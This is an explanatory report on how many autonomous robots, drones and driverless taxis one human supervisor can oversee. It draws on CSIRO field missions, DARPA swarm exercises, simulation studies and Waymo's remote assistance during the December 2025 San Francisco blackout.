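| 5 and 6 | 14 | 7 |
| 7 and 8 | 14 | 14 |
| 9 and 10 | 15 | 14 |
| 11 and 12 | 16 | 16 |
| Total out of 96 | 90 | 79 |

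Robinson and colleagues give the autonomous total as 81. The difference matches two objects in mission 8 that came too late to score.

In the table, missions with direction averaged 1.8 more objects than those without. With only six pairs, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about one object fewer to five more, so the experiment does not establish that direction improves the score. Missions 5 and 6 account for seven of the 11 extra objects. Without them, the totals are 76 out of 80 with direction and 72 without.

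The other measures were mixed:

| Measure | With direction | Without direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Distance travelled | 9.5 km | 8.3 km |
| Average time to first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average wait before the operator reviewed a detection | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from review to score | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |
| Safety events | 2 | 3 |

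The supervised team made the first detection sooner in all six pairs, which is the most consistent result, although in two pairs it was ahead by only three or four seconds. The safety result is much weaker because five events, including a fall into a ditch and a robot pulling on a temporary fence, are too few to show that either arrangement is safer.

Operators responded more slowly when they were also directing the robots. In mission 1, a robot detected the mannequin representing a survivor after 43 seconds. The operator did not look at the image until almost 11 minutes into the mission, and the report scored nearly three minutes later. In the matching autonomous mission, the robots took more than four minutes to detect the mannequin, but the report scored six minutes earlier than in mission 1.

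Mission 1 was the extreme case. On average across all six pairs, the supervised robots detected the mannequin 54 seconds sooner, but the operator looked at the image 17 seconds later. The order of the missions may have exaggerated the difference in response times, because by the time operators reviewed detections in the autonomous missions, they had already seen the same objects on the same course. Robinson and colleagues add that the operators were not told to respond as fast as possible.

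### When operators stepped in

The supervised teams spent 70 per cent of mission time in directed autonomy and 12 per cent in full autonomy. Operators used the joystick for about two minutes per mission on average. The study gives this as both 7.6 and 1.25 per cent of mission time, with no explanation for the difference, but both shares are small.

Operators mostly intervened to save time. They sent robots to unexplored areas, kept two robots from searching the same place and pushed robots through narrow gaps. Sometimes they used knowledge that the software lacked. After a playground had been searched, one operator kept other robots out of it because he considered it dangerous for them. In an earlier mission, he had worked out the position of an object that the software had placed incorrectly.

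Operator direction mattered most in missions 5 and 6, where a chair partly blocked a tight gap in the course. In the autonomous mission, a robot got past the gap but did not continue because the software did not create a task beyond it. The operator thought that driving the robot briefly by joystick or setting a couple of waypoints would have solved the problem. In the directed mission, the robots searched the area beyond the gap and found twice as many objects.

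The difficulty of the course does not fully explain the result, because an autonomous team searched the same course in mission 8 and found 14 objects, as many as either supervised team. The software could search the course well but did not always do so. An operator who prevents an occasional bad run may therefore be valuable even if most runs go equally well without an operator.

In more routine conditions, an operator's direction sometimes brought no benefit. Both teams found all 16 objects in missions 11 and 12, and the autonomous team found its last one almost four minutes sooner. In missions 1 and 2, both teams found 15 objects, but the supervised team found its last one nearly nine minutes sooner. If survivors have little time, that difference in speed could matter more than the equal scores.

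Operators can also cause accidents by intervening. In cave tests in 2020, CSIRO's tracked robots rolled over several times. Kottege and colleagues found that most rollovers happened while an operator was forcing a robot to go where its software would not drive it. They concluded that the software handled rough ground better than a remote driver, who had a limited view and a delayed signal. They also concluded that human input still considerably improved the software's wider map of the site. This supports leaving the driving to the robot and letting the supervisor influence where it searches.

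### Trust and understanding

After watching the autonomous missions, both operators said that the robots were more capable than they had thought and that they would intervene less in future. In mission 8, for example, one operator expected the route the robots chose to leave too little time to cover the course, but the robots covered it quickly.

In the same example, even an expert could not predict the robots' behaviour well. Operators could not always tell why a robot had chosen a direction or whether it had a fault. One operator learned of motor failures only by noticing that a robot had not moved. The operators wanted alerts and a clearer view of what was causing the robots difficulty. Emergency services similarly want to be able to follow what drones are doing.

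Both operators rated the supervised missions as more demanding in mental load, effort and time pressure. One said of direct control, "as soon as you have to grab the joystick, you can't do anything else." Watching without being allowed to help was less stressful but more frustrating. Even with less to do, one operator submitted some reports late during mission 12 because watching the robots distracted him.

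Greater trust is useful only if it matches the robots' reliability. The operators had good reason to leave the robots alone in light of mission 12, but mission 6 showed why they should keep watching. An operator who had seen only mission 12 might wait too long when a robot stopped at a gap. One operator also said that it was easier to relax about safety because observers were following the robots. A rescue service could not put an observer beside each robot in a collapsed mine.

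### What the missions can establish

The experiment used real robots on difficult ground, which makes it more informative than most simulations. But it had only two operators, both experts, and three courses, at a site run by the organisation that developed the robots and employed most of the researchers. The results do not show how a firefighter with two days of training would perform. They might add less than the experts did, or might cause accidents by taking control too often.

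The conditions may have favoured the autonomous teams. Kottege and colleagues acknowledge that their system's strengths and weaknesses reflected the places where they regularly tested it, including a CSIRO site in Brisbane with a tunnel and industrial buildings. The courses were also fairly easy to search in half an hour. When both teams find nearly all 16 objects, the score cannot show much difference between them. By comparison, the best teams in the 2021 final found only 23 of 40.

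Communications were also better than in the final, because the researchers had placed the relays in advance. This helped operators direct the robots. On a course with long radio failures, operators would have fewer chances to intervene, but their early instructions might be more valuable, as with the Spot and the train tracks. The experiment did not test which effect is larger.

It also did not test whether software could replace the person who checked the detections. CSIRO set its detectors to accept many false alarms because a person would review them. Without that person, the software would have to reject most of the false alarms itself and would probably miss more real objects. The autonomous score of 79 therefore does not estimate what the robots could have achieved with nobody involved.

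### Whether newer robots would close the gap

The robots' autonomy was among the best available in 2021, so the operators' advantage did not come from using weak robots. CSIRO tied for the top score in the final and produced the most accurate map, and *Multi-Robot System for Cooperative Exploration in Unknown Environments* (2025) still uses teams from the competition as its examples of work in the field. However, this autonomy is now five years old.

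A newer system could plausibly remove much of the difference between autonomous and supervised teams. The autonomous teams already matched the supervised ones in three pairs, and their worst result occurred because the software did not create a task beyond a gap. Software that recognises doorways and detects large unsearched areas could correct such mistakes without an operator. It would have to do this reliably in unfamiliar places, which 2026 research has not yet demonstrated in a comparable field test.

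*Persistent LLM Orchestration of Heterogeneous Robot Teams via Partial Delegation* (2026) gives part of the supervisor's job to a language model. The model directs the team and delegates exploration to a separate program, which updates the search without further input from the model. The researchers tested their most complex rescue missions only in simulation, which may not have revealed problems caused by falls, damaged relays and misleading camera images.

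Another simulation raises doubts about using search speed to judge a rescue system. *PA-SaR* (2026) compared supervised and unsupervised robot teams in 100 matched runs with ten victims each. The supervised teams explored faster but rescued fewer people, an average of 2.21 per run compared with 2.83 for the unsupervised teams (p < 0.001). Only one of the four robots in each team could carry out rescues, so faster exploration did not necessarily lead to more rescues. The result is weak evidence about expert human operators, but it is a reason to measure rescues as well as discoveries in field trials.

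DARPA still gives people a substantial role. In its Triage Challenge, in which robots assess casualties, DARPA (2026) allows each team up to five members, divided as the team wishes between the command post and the launch area. Teams may also use input from a medic. Because people can help, the competition will not measure how well the robots perform alone, though the rules do not establish that the robots need five people.

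A better test would use unfamiliar courses, real communication failures and operators from rescue services. It would vary the order of the missions and include a third condition in which software submits reports without human review. If the true benefit and the variation between missions are similar to those in the CSIRO experiment, researchers would need about 20 pairs of missions to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the benefit. They would need far more to find out whether an operator prevents rare accidents.

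## One supervisor for many vehicles: DARPA's swarm exercises

CSIRO's supervisor in the underground final struggled to locate the last few objects while managing four ground robots and two drones. A simple formula estimates fan-out, the number of vehicles one person can supervise:

fan-out = (time a vehicle can work alone / time it needs from the operator) + 1

If each drone can search for 240 seconds before it needs 30 seconds of the operator's attention, the operator can help eight other drones while one works alone. The fan-out is therefore 240 / 30 + 1 = 9.

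Drones also wait while the operator notices a request and remembers what that drone was doing. If this wait adds 30 seconds to each interaction, the fan-out falls to 240 / (30 + 30) + 1 = 5.

Both figures are upper limits, because the formula assumes that the drones need help one at a time. Nine drones that each need 30 seconds in every 270 keep the operator busy without a break. If a storm means all nine need help at once, the last one waits four minutes. *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction* (2018) covers models that handle waiting better by treating the operator as a server with a queue. In these models, the vehicles' autonomy determines how often tasks arrive, and the operator's workload affects how long each task takes.

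The formula also wrongly treats each vehicle in a coordinated group as a separate job, when one instruction can direct many vehicles at once. If a 30-second instruction keeps ten drones busy for 240 seconds, the formula gives nine groups, or 90 drones. But the number of pairs that might block each other rises from 45 with ten drones to 4,950 with 100, so each drone may need help sooner as the group grows. The formula also leaves out the time an operator needs to understand what the whole group is doing.

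### Choosing tactics for groups

DARPA's OFFSET programme (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) aimed to launch 250 air and ground vehicles from a small area (Brown, 2023, *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*). An operator who took 30 seconds to give each vehicle one instruction would need more than two hours to instruct them all, but the programme's small aircraft could fly for only 10 to 20 minutes.

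Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, describe how one of the programme's two main teams avoided this problem. The team, called CCAST, included Raytheon BBN, Oregon State University and the company SIFT. Its operator, the swarm commander, wore a virtual-reality headset that showed the vehicles moving over a three-dimensional model of the town. The commander directed groups like this:

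1. Before the mission, the team wrote a plan in several phases and tested it in a simulator. The commander started each part of the plan with a signal.
2. During the mission, the commander could add tactics, such as selecting a building and ordering surveillance of it.
3. A central program, the dispatcher, assigned nearby vehicles with the right equipment. Surveillance of a building, for example, needed some aircraft with forward-facing cameras and one with a camera facing down.
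4. The vehicles planned their own routes. For some tactics the dispatcher kept them apart, and for others they shared their positions and avoided each other.
5. When an aircraft's battery ran low, another could take its place automatically.

People set the objective and wrote the main plan, while software chose the vehicles and routes. The commander could stop a tactic or order vehicles back to the launch area. The commander could also choose vehicles individually, which gave more control but took longer.

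Other OFFSET researchers reduced the commander's work further. In *Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (2020), the operator marks important areas on a tablet and the vehicles spread out to match, so no one has to assign each vehicle a position. The researchers tried this at an earlier field exercise but left measuring its effect on the operator's mental load for a later test.

### The final exercise

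The last OFFSET exercise took place in November 2021 in a US Army training town at Fort Campbell. CCAST's vehicles had to gather information around the buildings, use it to find a high-value target, and secure the target. Printed tags represented people, explosives and clues, and were much easier to recognise than the real things. Some tags could disable a vehicle by Bluetooth until a simulated medic revived it.

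Adams and colleagues measured the commanders' workload during 12 shifts. A chest strap recorded heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter recorded background noise. Every five seconds, software used these readings to estimate overall workload on a scale from 0 to 100. An estimate of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload. About every ten minutes, the commanders also rated their own workload, stress and fatigue.

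Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1 per cent, although the paper gives 3.2) reached the overload threshold, or about 31 minutes in 17 hours. None showed underload. Overload occurred in eight of the 12 shifts but was much more common in some than in others. The table shows the three shifts that Adams and colleagues examined most closely.

| Shift | Commanders | Vehicles available | Overload estimates |
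|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November, morning | One | 91 physical, with 30 simulated added later | 127 of 1,648 (7.7%) |
| 17 November, midday | One | 81 physical and up to 125 simulated, in changing combinations | 76 of 1,250 (6.1%) |
| 18 November, afternoon | Two | 140 physical, with 50 simulated added later | 0 of 1,046, for the one commander measured |

On 16 November, DARPA's guests watched the first 35 minutes, while the team tried to keep as many vehicles moving as possible. During that time, 16.2 per cent of the workload estimates showed overload, compared with 4.7 per cent afterwards. Some of the work came from crowding near the launch area, where vehicles blocked each other and the commander stepped in earlier than usual instead of leaving them to clear the blockage themselves.

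The shift's highest estimate and the day's longest spell of overload both came while the commander was trying to understand the state of the group. The estimate reached 70.23 as the commander tried to find out which aircraft were still blocked and whether the returning ones had finished their tasks or been disabled. The overload lasted three minutes and 35 seconds, while the commander was working out how many vehicles were still active, how many were disabled and how many aircraft needed new batteries.

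The longest overload of the exercise came the next day and lasted four minutes and 15 seconds. The radio network kept failing, and the team had switched to 30 simulated vehicles, but system faults made these hard to command. Later in the same shift, the commander had more than 100 simulated vehicles working, and the workload estimates rose but mostly stayed in the normal range. The smaller group was therefore harder to manage, because it was not responding to commands.

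The team then launched physical aircraft in strong, gusting wind. The commander's display was not receiving position data, and some older drones began to fall out of the sky almost immediately. Adams and colleagues think the wind probably tilted them further than their software could handle. Other team members asked the commander to bring the drones back. The commander had full authority to do so but could not issue the orders until the data returned several minutes later.

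### What evidence from two commanders can support

Adams and colleagues answer their title's question with "Yes!" and report that the commanders completed their missions, often in difficult conditions. But the measurements mostly concern workload, so they give little idea of how well the swarm searched.

On 16 November the commander deployed 103 different vehicles over the shift, but at least 12 were simulated, and the 103 were never all active at once. Simulated vehicles carried out their tasks automatically and could not block each other. In the shift with 140 physical vehicles, two commanders divided the town between them. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET system, which was meant to let one operator command more than 150 vehicles.

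"One person" refers only to the commander. Other people watched for safety hazards, changed batteries, ran the dispatcher and walked through the launch area to revive disabled aircraft. A team leader sometimes told the commander what to do next. A fire service that planned its staffing around a single commander would also need to fill all these jobs.

Both commanders had worked on the project for four years and had helped develop the system. Twelve shifts show how their workload varied from day to day, but not how other people would manage. Even if the two had been chosen at random from trained soldiers, their success would be consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with as few as 22 per cent of such soldiers being able to do the job.

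The workload estimates have errors in both directions. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers estimated visual workload using an average from a model of a different task. That average could be too low for someone watching a swarm in virtual reality. The noise meter also failed at some point in every shift. Stress raises heart rate and breathing, which probably made the estimates of physical workload too high. On 16 November, the commander gave stress the highest possible rating shortly before the shift.

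The evidence supports the limited claim that two experts could direct a large, partly simulated swarm for hours with only short periods of estimated overload. Oregon State University, where Adams works, was more confident. In *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, it answered "Absolutely" to the question of whether one person can supervise such a swarm. Adams was more careful in The Engineer's *100 strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*, which quotes her as calling the work a "first step" towards the data that large delivery fleets would need.

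One commander's comments also show that group tactics depend on reliable automatic assignment. The commander felt "red lined" when they had to keep creating tactics by hand and could not trust the software to assign vehicles. If automatic assignment fails, the commander has to go back to choosing vehicles individually, and the original fan-out formula applies again.

### An assistant that warns the operator

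Controlled studies use smaller fleets, but they can compare the same people under different conditions. In *Human-Autonomy Teaming Assistant to Support Small Uncrewed Aircraft Systems for Wildland Firefighting*, Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues tested ten certified drone pilots in a NASA simulation. Each pilot supervised four drones mapping a wildfire and the lines that bulldozers had cleared to contain it.

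The pilots each flew four trials of about 15 minutes, two with a software assistant and two without. In one type of trial, a drone's battery began to drain unusually fast, and in the other, worsening weather affected all four drones. The assistant showed a risk score from 0 to 100 and sent a message when the score changed. At a score of 50, the assistant recommended a response, such as bringing a drone back to base. The pilot could ask for the reason and made the final decision.

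| Emergency | Pilots who acted without the assistant | Pilots who acted with it |
|---|---|---|
| Battery fault in one drone | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Bad weather for all four drones | 5 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The assistant made no significant difference to the pilots' ratings of workload, situation awareness or trust after each trial. Average workload was 20.93 out of 100 with the assistant and 22.37 without it. Most pilots without the assistant missed the battery fault even though their workload was low. A fleet can therefore be too large for an operator to notice a failing drone even when the workload feels comfortable.

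Dulchinos and colleagues also report no significant difference in objective performance. But for the battery fault, eight pilots acted only when they had the assistant, and none acted only without it. A standard test for paired results gives p = 0.008, so this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for a difference in bad weather is weaker (p = 0.06). Pilots who responded to the weather took an average of 33.5 seconds with the assistant and 66.8 seconds without it, but the second average covers only five pilots.

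The simulation favoured the assistant because the researchers had scripted its warnings to match the emergencies. All but one pilot followed its recommendations in both assisted trials. Following them was correct here, but the trials did not test what the pilots would have done if the assistant had missed the fault or recommended the wrong response. A pilot who relies on warnings may also stop checking the batteries.

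### Advice, consent and veto

The other experiment included software mistakes. In *Teammates Instead of Tools* (2022), researchers from Florida Tech, the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the company Aptima asked 49 people to supervise four simulated drones looking for soldiers. The analysis included 41 of them. Their average age was 24, and more than half had never used a drone.

The drones flew themselves and photographed possible targets. Participants had to make sure each target was correctly labelled as friendly, enemy or neutral, then choose a road without enemies for a supply convoy. Each participant completed a five-minute mission in each of four conditions, in varying order. The drones missed two targets in every mission, and in the three conditions where they labelled targets, they also got two labels wrong.

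| Condition | What the software did after taking a photograph | Wrong roads chosen, out of 41 | Average rating of effectiveness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Nothing more | 4 | 3.7 |
| Advice | Suggested a label | 0 | 3.3 |
| Consent | Selected a label for the participant to confirm or change | 1 | 4.1 |
| Veto | Confirmed the label itself, and the participant could change it later | 2 | 3.7 |

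Participants in the veto condition had less control than its name implies, because they could change a label only after the software had confirmed it. This arrangement is closer to level 7 than to level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, since at level 7 the computer acts and then informs the operator.

Participants labelled more targets correctly in the consent and veto conditions than in the other two (F(2.41, 89.15) = 5.59, p = 0.003). They also reported less workload and stress. But a participant who did nothing in the veto condition would still have scored well, because the software correctly labelled 22 of the 24 targets it found. The higher score in that condition is therefore not evidence that people supervised better.

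The software's mistakes are a better test of supervision. In the veto condition, participants corrected the smallest share of wrong labels and found the fewest missed targets. The researchers suggest that they became complacent. Participants corrected the most mistakes in the consent condition, which still required them to look at each target. There were too few wrong roads to rank the conditions on that measure.

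Trust ratings did not differ significantly between conditions (F(3, 120) = 1.34, p = 0.262). The researchers also counted how often participants took their own photographs, as a sign of distrust in the drones. Participants did this most in the advice condition, but the combined analysis of trust and distrust narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.06). People may also take extra photographs because they have time, whether or not they trust the drones.

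A more serious problem is that the researchers removed six people because their average trust scores or photograph counts were unusually high or low. They were the participants most likely to show that some people trust automation far too much or too little. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that autonomy doesn't affect trust, but better evidence that people can report similar trust under two arrangements while catching fewer mistakes under one.

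Operator consent worked well with about two dozen targets in five minutes, or roughly one every 12 seconds. With 100 drones each finding targets at the same rate, an operator would have about half a second per target. The operator of a large fleet would have to approve actions in groups or approve only the most serious ones, and the experiment tested neither approach.

### What limits the number

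When every vehicle needs regular instructions, the supervisor's attention limits how many vehicles one person can handle, but good software can almost remove this limit. Adams, Sanchez and colleagues (2024), in *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation*, tested six pilots on a simulator from Wing, a drone delivery company. The pilots supervised either 25 to 30 drones in flight or a planned 80 to 100. Overall workload did not differ significantly between the two conditions and generally stayed in the normal range. The pilots spent most of their time watching for crewed aircraft, which does not take much more work with each extra drone.

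Six pilots are too few to support the researchers' claim that these results "debunk the traditional theory" that supervising more drones harms a pilot's performance. All of them supervised the larger fleet in their second session, so practice may have hidden some of the extra difficulty. The drones also resolved most problems themselves, and the pilots knew roughly when to expect a weather update. The study supports the narrower conclusion that the number of drones matters little as long as each one needs almost nothing from the pilot.

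Simultaneous emergencies set a stricter limit. Suppose several drones over the flooded town need individual help, each takes 30 seconds, and each can hover safely for two minutes. The operator can reach the fifth drone just in time, but not the sixth. This limit is the same for a fleet of six or 60, but a larger fleet is more likely to have six problems at once, particularly if the drones share a radio network or fly in the same wind. A driverless taxi company faces the same problem when many cars stop together.

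A commander can solve many of these problems at once with a single command, such as sending every drone home. But the commander at Fort Campbell could not recall the falling drones because the command system had failed too. Each drone therefore needs to enter a fallback state without waiting for an order.

Adding operators can also help. Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson (2023), in *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, describe several operators sharing a pool of drones, but note that many questions about how they would work together remain open. Coordination was limited between CCAST's two commanders, who could talk to each other but could not see each other's tactics until the orders went out. The commander whose workload was measured was never overloaded during that shift, but network faults kept many vehicles from flying, so the second commander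 may not have been the reason.

An operator's understanding of the group is the hardest limit to overcome through engineering. This limit affected commanders with 30 vehicles as well as those with 100, and most of NASA's unassisted pilots missed a failing battery while supervising only four drones. It also determines how quickly an operator can respond to an emergency, because someone who does not know which drones are in trouble cannot help them in the right order. Group tactics make understanding harder in one respect, because a commander who did not choose the individual vehicles knows less about where each one is and why.

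The right number of drones for a fire service is therefore the most whose failures its commander can notice, understand and deal with in time, even if the law allows more. The service can find this number by adding simultaneous drone failures to the commander's long test sessions and measuring how long the commander takes to bring the drones to safety.

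## Remote assistance for driverless taxi fleets

Driverless taxi companies face a problem similar to the swarm commander's, because a small staff has to help a large fleet. In February 2026, Waymo had about 3,000 cars and about 70 people on duty to help them, or roughly 43 cars per person, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The fleet had grown by about half by the end of November, when Rivers (2026) counted 4,488 cars in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The staffing figure dates from February, so the current ratio is uncertain.

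### How a car gets help

The staff, called remote assistance agents, do not watch the cars. They answer requests from the cars' software. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) explains the procedure, and the company gave more detail in a letter that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) published:

1. The car meets something unclear, such as traffic cones that could be closing either of two lanes.
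2. Its software sends a question, and the system finds a free agent with a certificate for that type of question.
3. The agent looks at live video from the car and a 3D picture of what its software has detected, and can rewind the video.
4. The agent answers the question or, in the hardest cases, proposes a path.
5. The software checks the answer against its sensors and accepts or rejects it. In one of Waymo's videos, a car delays following a proposed path because a cyclist is about to cross it.
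6. The agent returns to the pool. If the car still cannot move, a roadside crew can come and drive it away.

The passenger chooses the destination, and the software plans the route, steers and brakes. Waymo can suspend the service or recall its cars. Police officers and firefighters can switch off automated driving in a stopped car and move the car themselves.

In remote driving, a person steers and brakes using a video feed, so even a short delay matters. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 30 mph travels about four metres in that time. Delay matters less in remote assistance, because an answer about which lane the cones close will usually still be right a third of a second later.

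Tesla told the senator that its staff can, as a last resort, take control of a car moving at 2 mph or less and drive it at up to 10 mph. Waymo's more limited tool lets an agent prompt a car stopped on a fast road to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. As of February, Waymo had not used it outside training.

About half of Waymo's agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the other half work in two cities in the Philippines. The typical one-way signal delay is 150 milliseconds between a car and a US centre, and 250 milliseconds between a car and an overseas centre. Waymo says the average time from request to answer is "a matter of seconds", but doesn't give a number or a worst case.

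Agents attend lectures, shadow colleagues, practise on recordings of real events and work under supervision. They must pass a test for each type of request before they handle it, and requalify every six months. A US-based group of senior agents, the Event Response Team, deals with collisions and the police.

Waymo describes its remote assistance as advice, and told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that its software resolves most of the requests it sends before an agent answers. Dark traffic lights were an exception. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) explained that cars requesting confirmation at these lights wait until an agent responds, which puts the human in the loop for that action.

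In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman (2026) argues that the car and the remote staff should be judged on whether they are safe enough in combination. An investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board supports this view. A Waymo car relied on incorrect information from a remote agent and illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out. The software could have rejected the agent's answer but did not.

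### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation helped cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But some cars first requested confirmation from a remote agent. SFist's *Waymo Safety Concerns During Emergencies Being Discussed In SF Hearing* (2026) reports that Waymo had introduced this precaution during its early deployment and had not yet adapted it to its larger fleet.

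The times below come from Waymo's filing and from the mayor's text messages to the company's co-chief executive, which Mass Transit's *CA* (2026) quotes.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 | The first lights fail. The cars have no notable trouble for several hours. |
| About 15:00 | Waymo starts returning cars to the depot because its own buildings have lost power. |
| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual level, and answers slow down. |
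| 17:46 | The mayor reports a car blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire on Grant Avenue. |
| About 17:55 | Waymo suspends the service and tries to park its cars or bring them back. |
| 20:24 | The co-chief executive tells the mayor that all the locations he reported are clear. |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. After more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people retrieved the other cars. Waymo cautions that the total includes stops for ordinary congestion.

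The same percentages imply at most 63 retrievals. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that 63 cars stopped in intersections. These may be the same cars, but some of the cars Waymo retrieved had parked out of the way.

The stopped cars hindered emergency services in several places. A city supervisor, Bilal Mahmood, said they kept emergency vehicles from reaching the burning substation. GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі завмерли*, which summarises a Fast Company investigation of public records, reports that six cars blocked an intersection at Fisherman's Wharf and seven blocked a road at Alamo Square. One car delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes.

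The power cut overloaded Waymo's communication with the city as well as with its cars. Emergency dispatchers called the company 31 times and spent nearly three hours on the line. One city employee waited on hold for almost an hour, according to testimony in Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*. The head of the city's emergency department testified that police had to help clear cars from at least four intersections by calling Waymo, calling a tow truck or moving the cars themselves. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency workers had moved.

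Accounts of what caused the delays differ. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out mobile networks, and CBS News reports that the cars lost contact with their base. Waymo's filing attributes the delays to the number of requests and does not mention lost connections. The remedy depends on the cause, because extra agents can shorten a queue of requests but can't help a car that has no signal.

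### How a shared cause overwhelms the staff

A simple formula gives the number of agents who are busy at any moment:

staff busy = vehicles × requests per vehicle per hour × seconds per request / 3,600

Waymo does not disclose its request rate, so these figures are only illustrative. If 3,000 cars each send one request an hour and each request takes 30 seconds, the work occupies 3,000 × 1 × 30 / 3,600 = 25 people. A staff of 70 could handle up to 2.8 requests per car per hour, but four per car per hour would require 100 people.

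If each of 3,000 cars sends four requests an hour, 200 requests arrive each minute. Seventy agents can answer 140 a minute, so the queue at first grows by about 60 a minute. It eventually stops growing because waiting cars send no new requests. The agents can answer each car once every 21.4 minutes. A car that drives for 15 minutes between requests therefore waits for the other 6.4 minutes, and about 900 cars are waiting at any moment.

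On an ordinary day, cars meet confusing cones and double-parked lorries at unrelated times. A busy minute in Phoenix coincides with a quiet one in Austin, so total demand for remote assistance stays close to the average. Companies can therefore reasonably base staffing on the average, with some margin. A power cut breaks this pattern because hundreds of cars need help with the same problem at once.

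A failure in one city could be enough to overwhelm the staff. Suppose 829 cars are in a blackout at once while the other 2,171 continue to send one request an hour. The other cars keep 18 people busy, which leaves 52 for the cars in the blackout. They can keep up until each of those cars sends about 7.5 requests an hour, or one every eight minutes. A car that requests confirmation at most of the dark traffic lights on its route could easily exceed that rate.

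*How to Staff When Customers Arrive in Batches* (2019), a mathematical study of remote help for autonomous vehicles, finds that the size of a batch of requests affects performance more than the average rate at which requests arrive, and that a fast enough burst behaves much like a batch. A company that halves its average request rate may therefore need almost as many agents as before to handle the burst of requests during a blackout.

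The public figures do not fully explain what happened in San Francisco, though. If all 7,000 successful crossings had needed a 30-second answer within a single hour, they would have kept 58 agents busy. But the crossings were spread over the day, and only some needed an answer. If about 70 agents were on duty in December too, either the answers took much longer than 30 seconds or something else made the delays worse. Too few agents may have had the right certificate, cars may have sent repeated requests, or connections may have failed.

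The cars also blocked each other. A legal scholar writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a particular order. A remote agent who helps one car and then moves on to another elsewhere would have trouble working out that order.

### Later stoppages and the regulators

Waymo told the commission in January 2026 that an internal alert now warns staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, and that staff can mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. The company has also strengthened its plans for bringing in extra staff and says it has trained more than 30,000 emergency workers worldwide to deal with its cars, according to Blasting News' *Waymo* (2026). It did not say how many extra staff it could bring in.

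The changes were aimed at power cuts, but other problems that affect many cars at once have stopped vehicles since. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, crowds and unexpected road closures trapped about a dozen Waymo cars near the Golden Gate Bridge. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reports that some were stuck so long that their batteries ran out, and that tow trucks had to remove several.

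On 18 November, heavy rain flooded streets around the Bay Area. Waymo had followed the forecast and reduced its fleet beforehand, then paused the service at about 11 a.m. One car still blocked a flooded intersection and another broke down elsewhere, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Far fewer cars were stranded than in December, but the events are too different to show how much the early withdrawal helped.

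In March, a single stopped Waymo blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin. According to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), a police officer took about 30 seconds to get into the car and nearly a minute to switch off the automated driving and move it, with help from Waymo's staff. Waymo said the whole episode lasted under three minutes. At three minutes each, moving 63 cars would take about three hours of police time, not counting travel between them.

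California's two regulators, the Public Utilities Commission and the Department of Motor Vehicles, looked into the power cut, but neither appears to have published a finding. At a hearing in January, Waymo's lawyer called the number of stopped cars a trade secret. The company released it three weeks later but argued that the event raised no safety issue for the commission's new rules to address. Markey's investigation examined staffing in more detail, but all seven companies he asked refused to disclose how often their cars need help.

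The federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is reviewing how Waymo's software handles unexpected road blockages and behaves around emergency vehicles, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). In November, California banned Waymo from freeways after its cars entered closed lanes at roadworks.

Politicians have proposed rules aimed more directly at blocked roads. A San Francisco supervisor wants to fine companies whose cars obstruct an emergency response (ABC7 San Francisco, *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response*, 2026). After 4 July, the mayor asked for statewide standards for major events and emergencies (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown*, 2026). A similar proposal would set federal standards (Pho, *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, 2026).

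### More staff, fewer questions or a better fallback

Hiring more agents is the most obvious remedy. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Missy Cummings, a former adviser to NHTSA, wants the federal government to make companies keep backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. But in the example above, a company that kept 100 agents on duty for emergencies would have 75 idle on an average day. It also couldn't wait until an emergency to recruit the extra agents, because agents need training and a certificate for each type of request.

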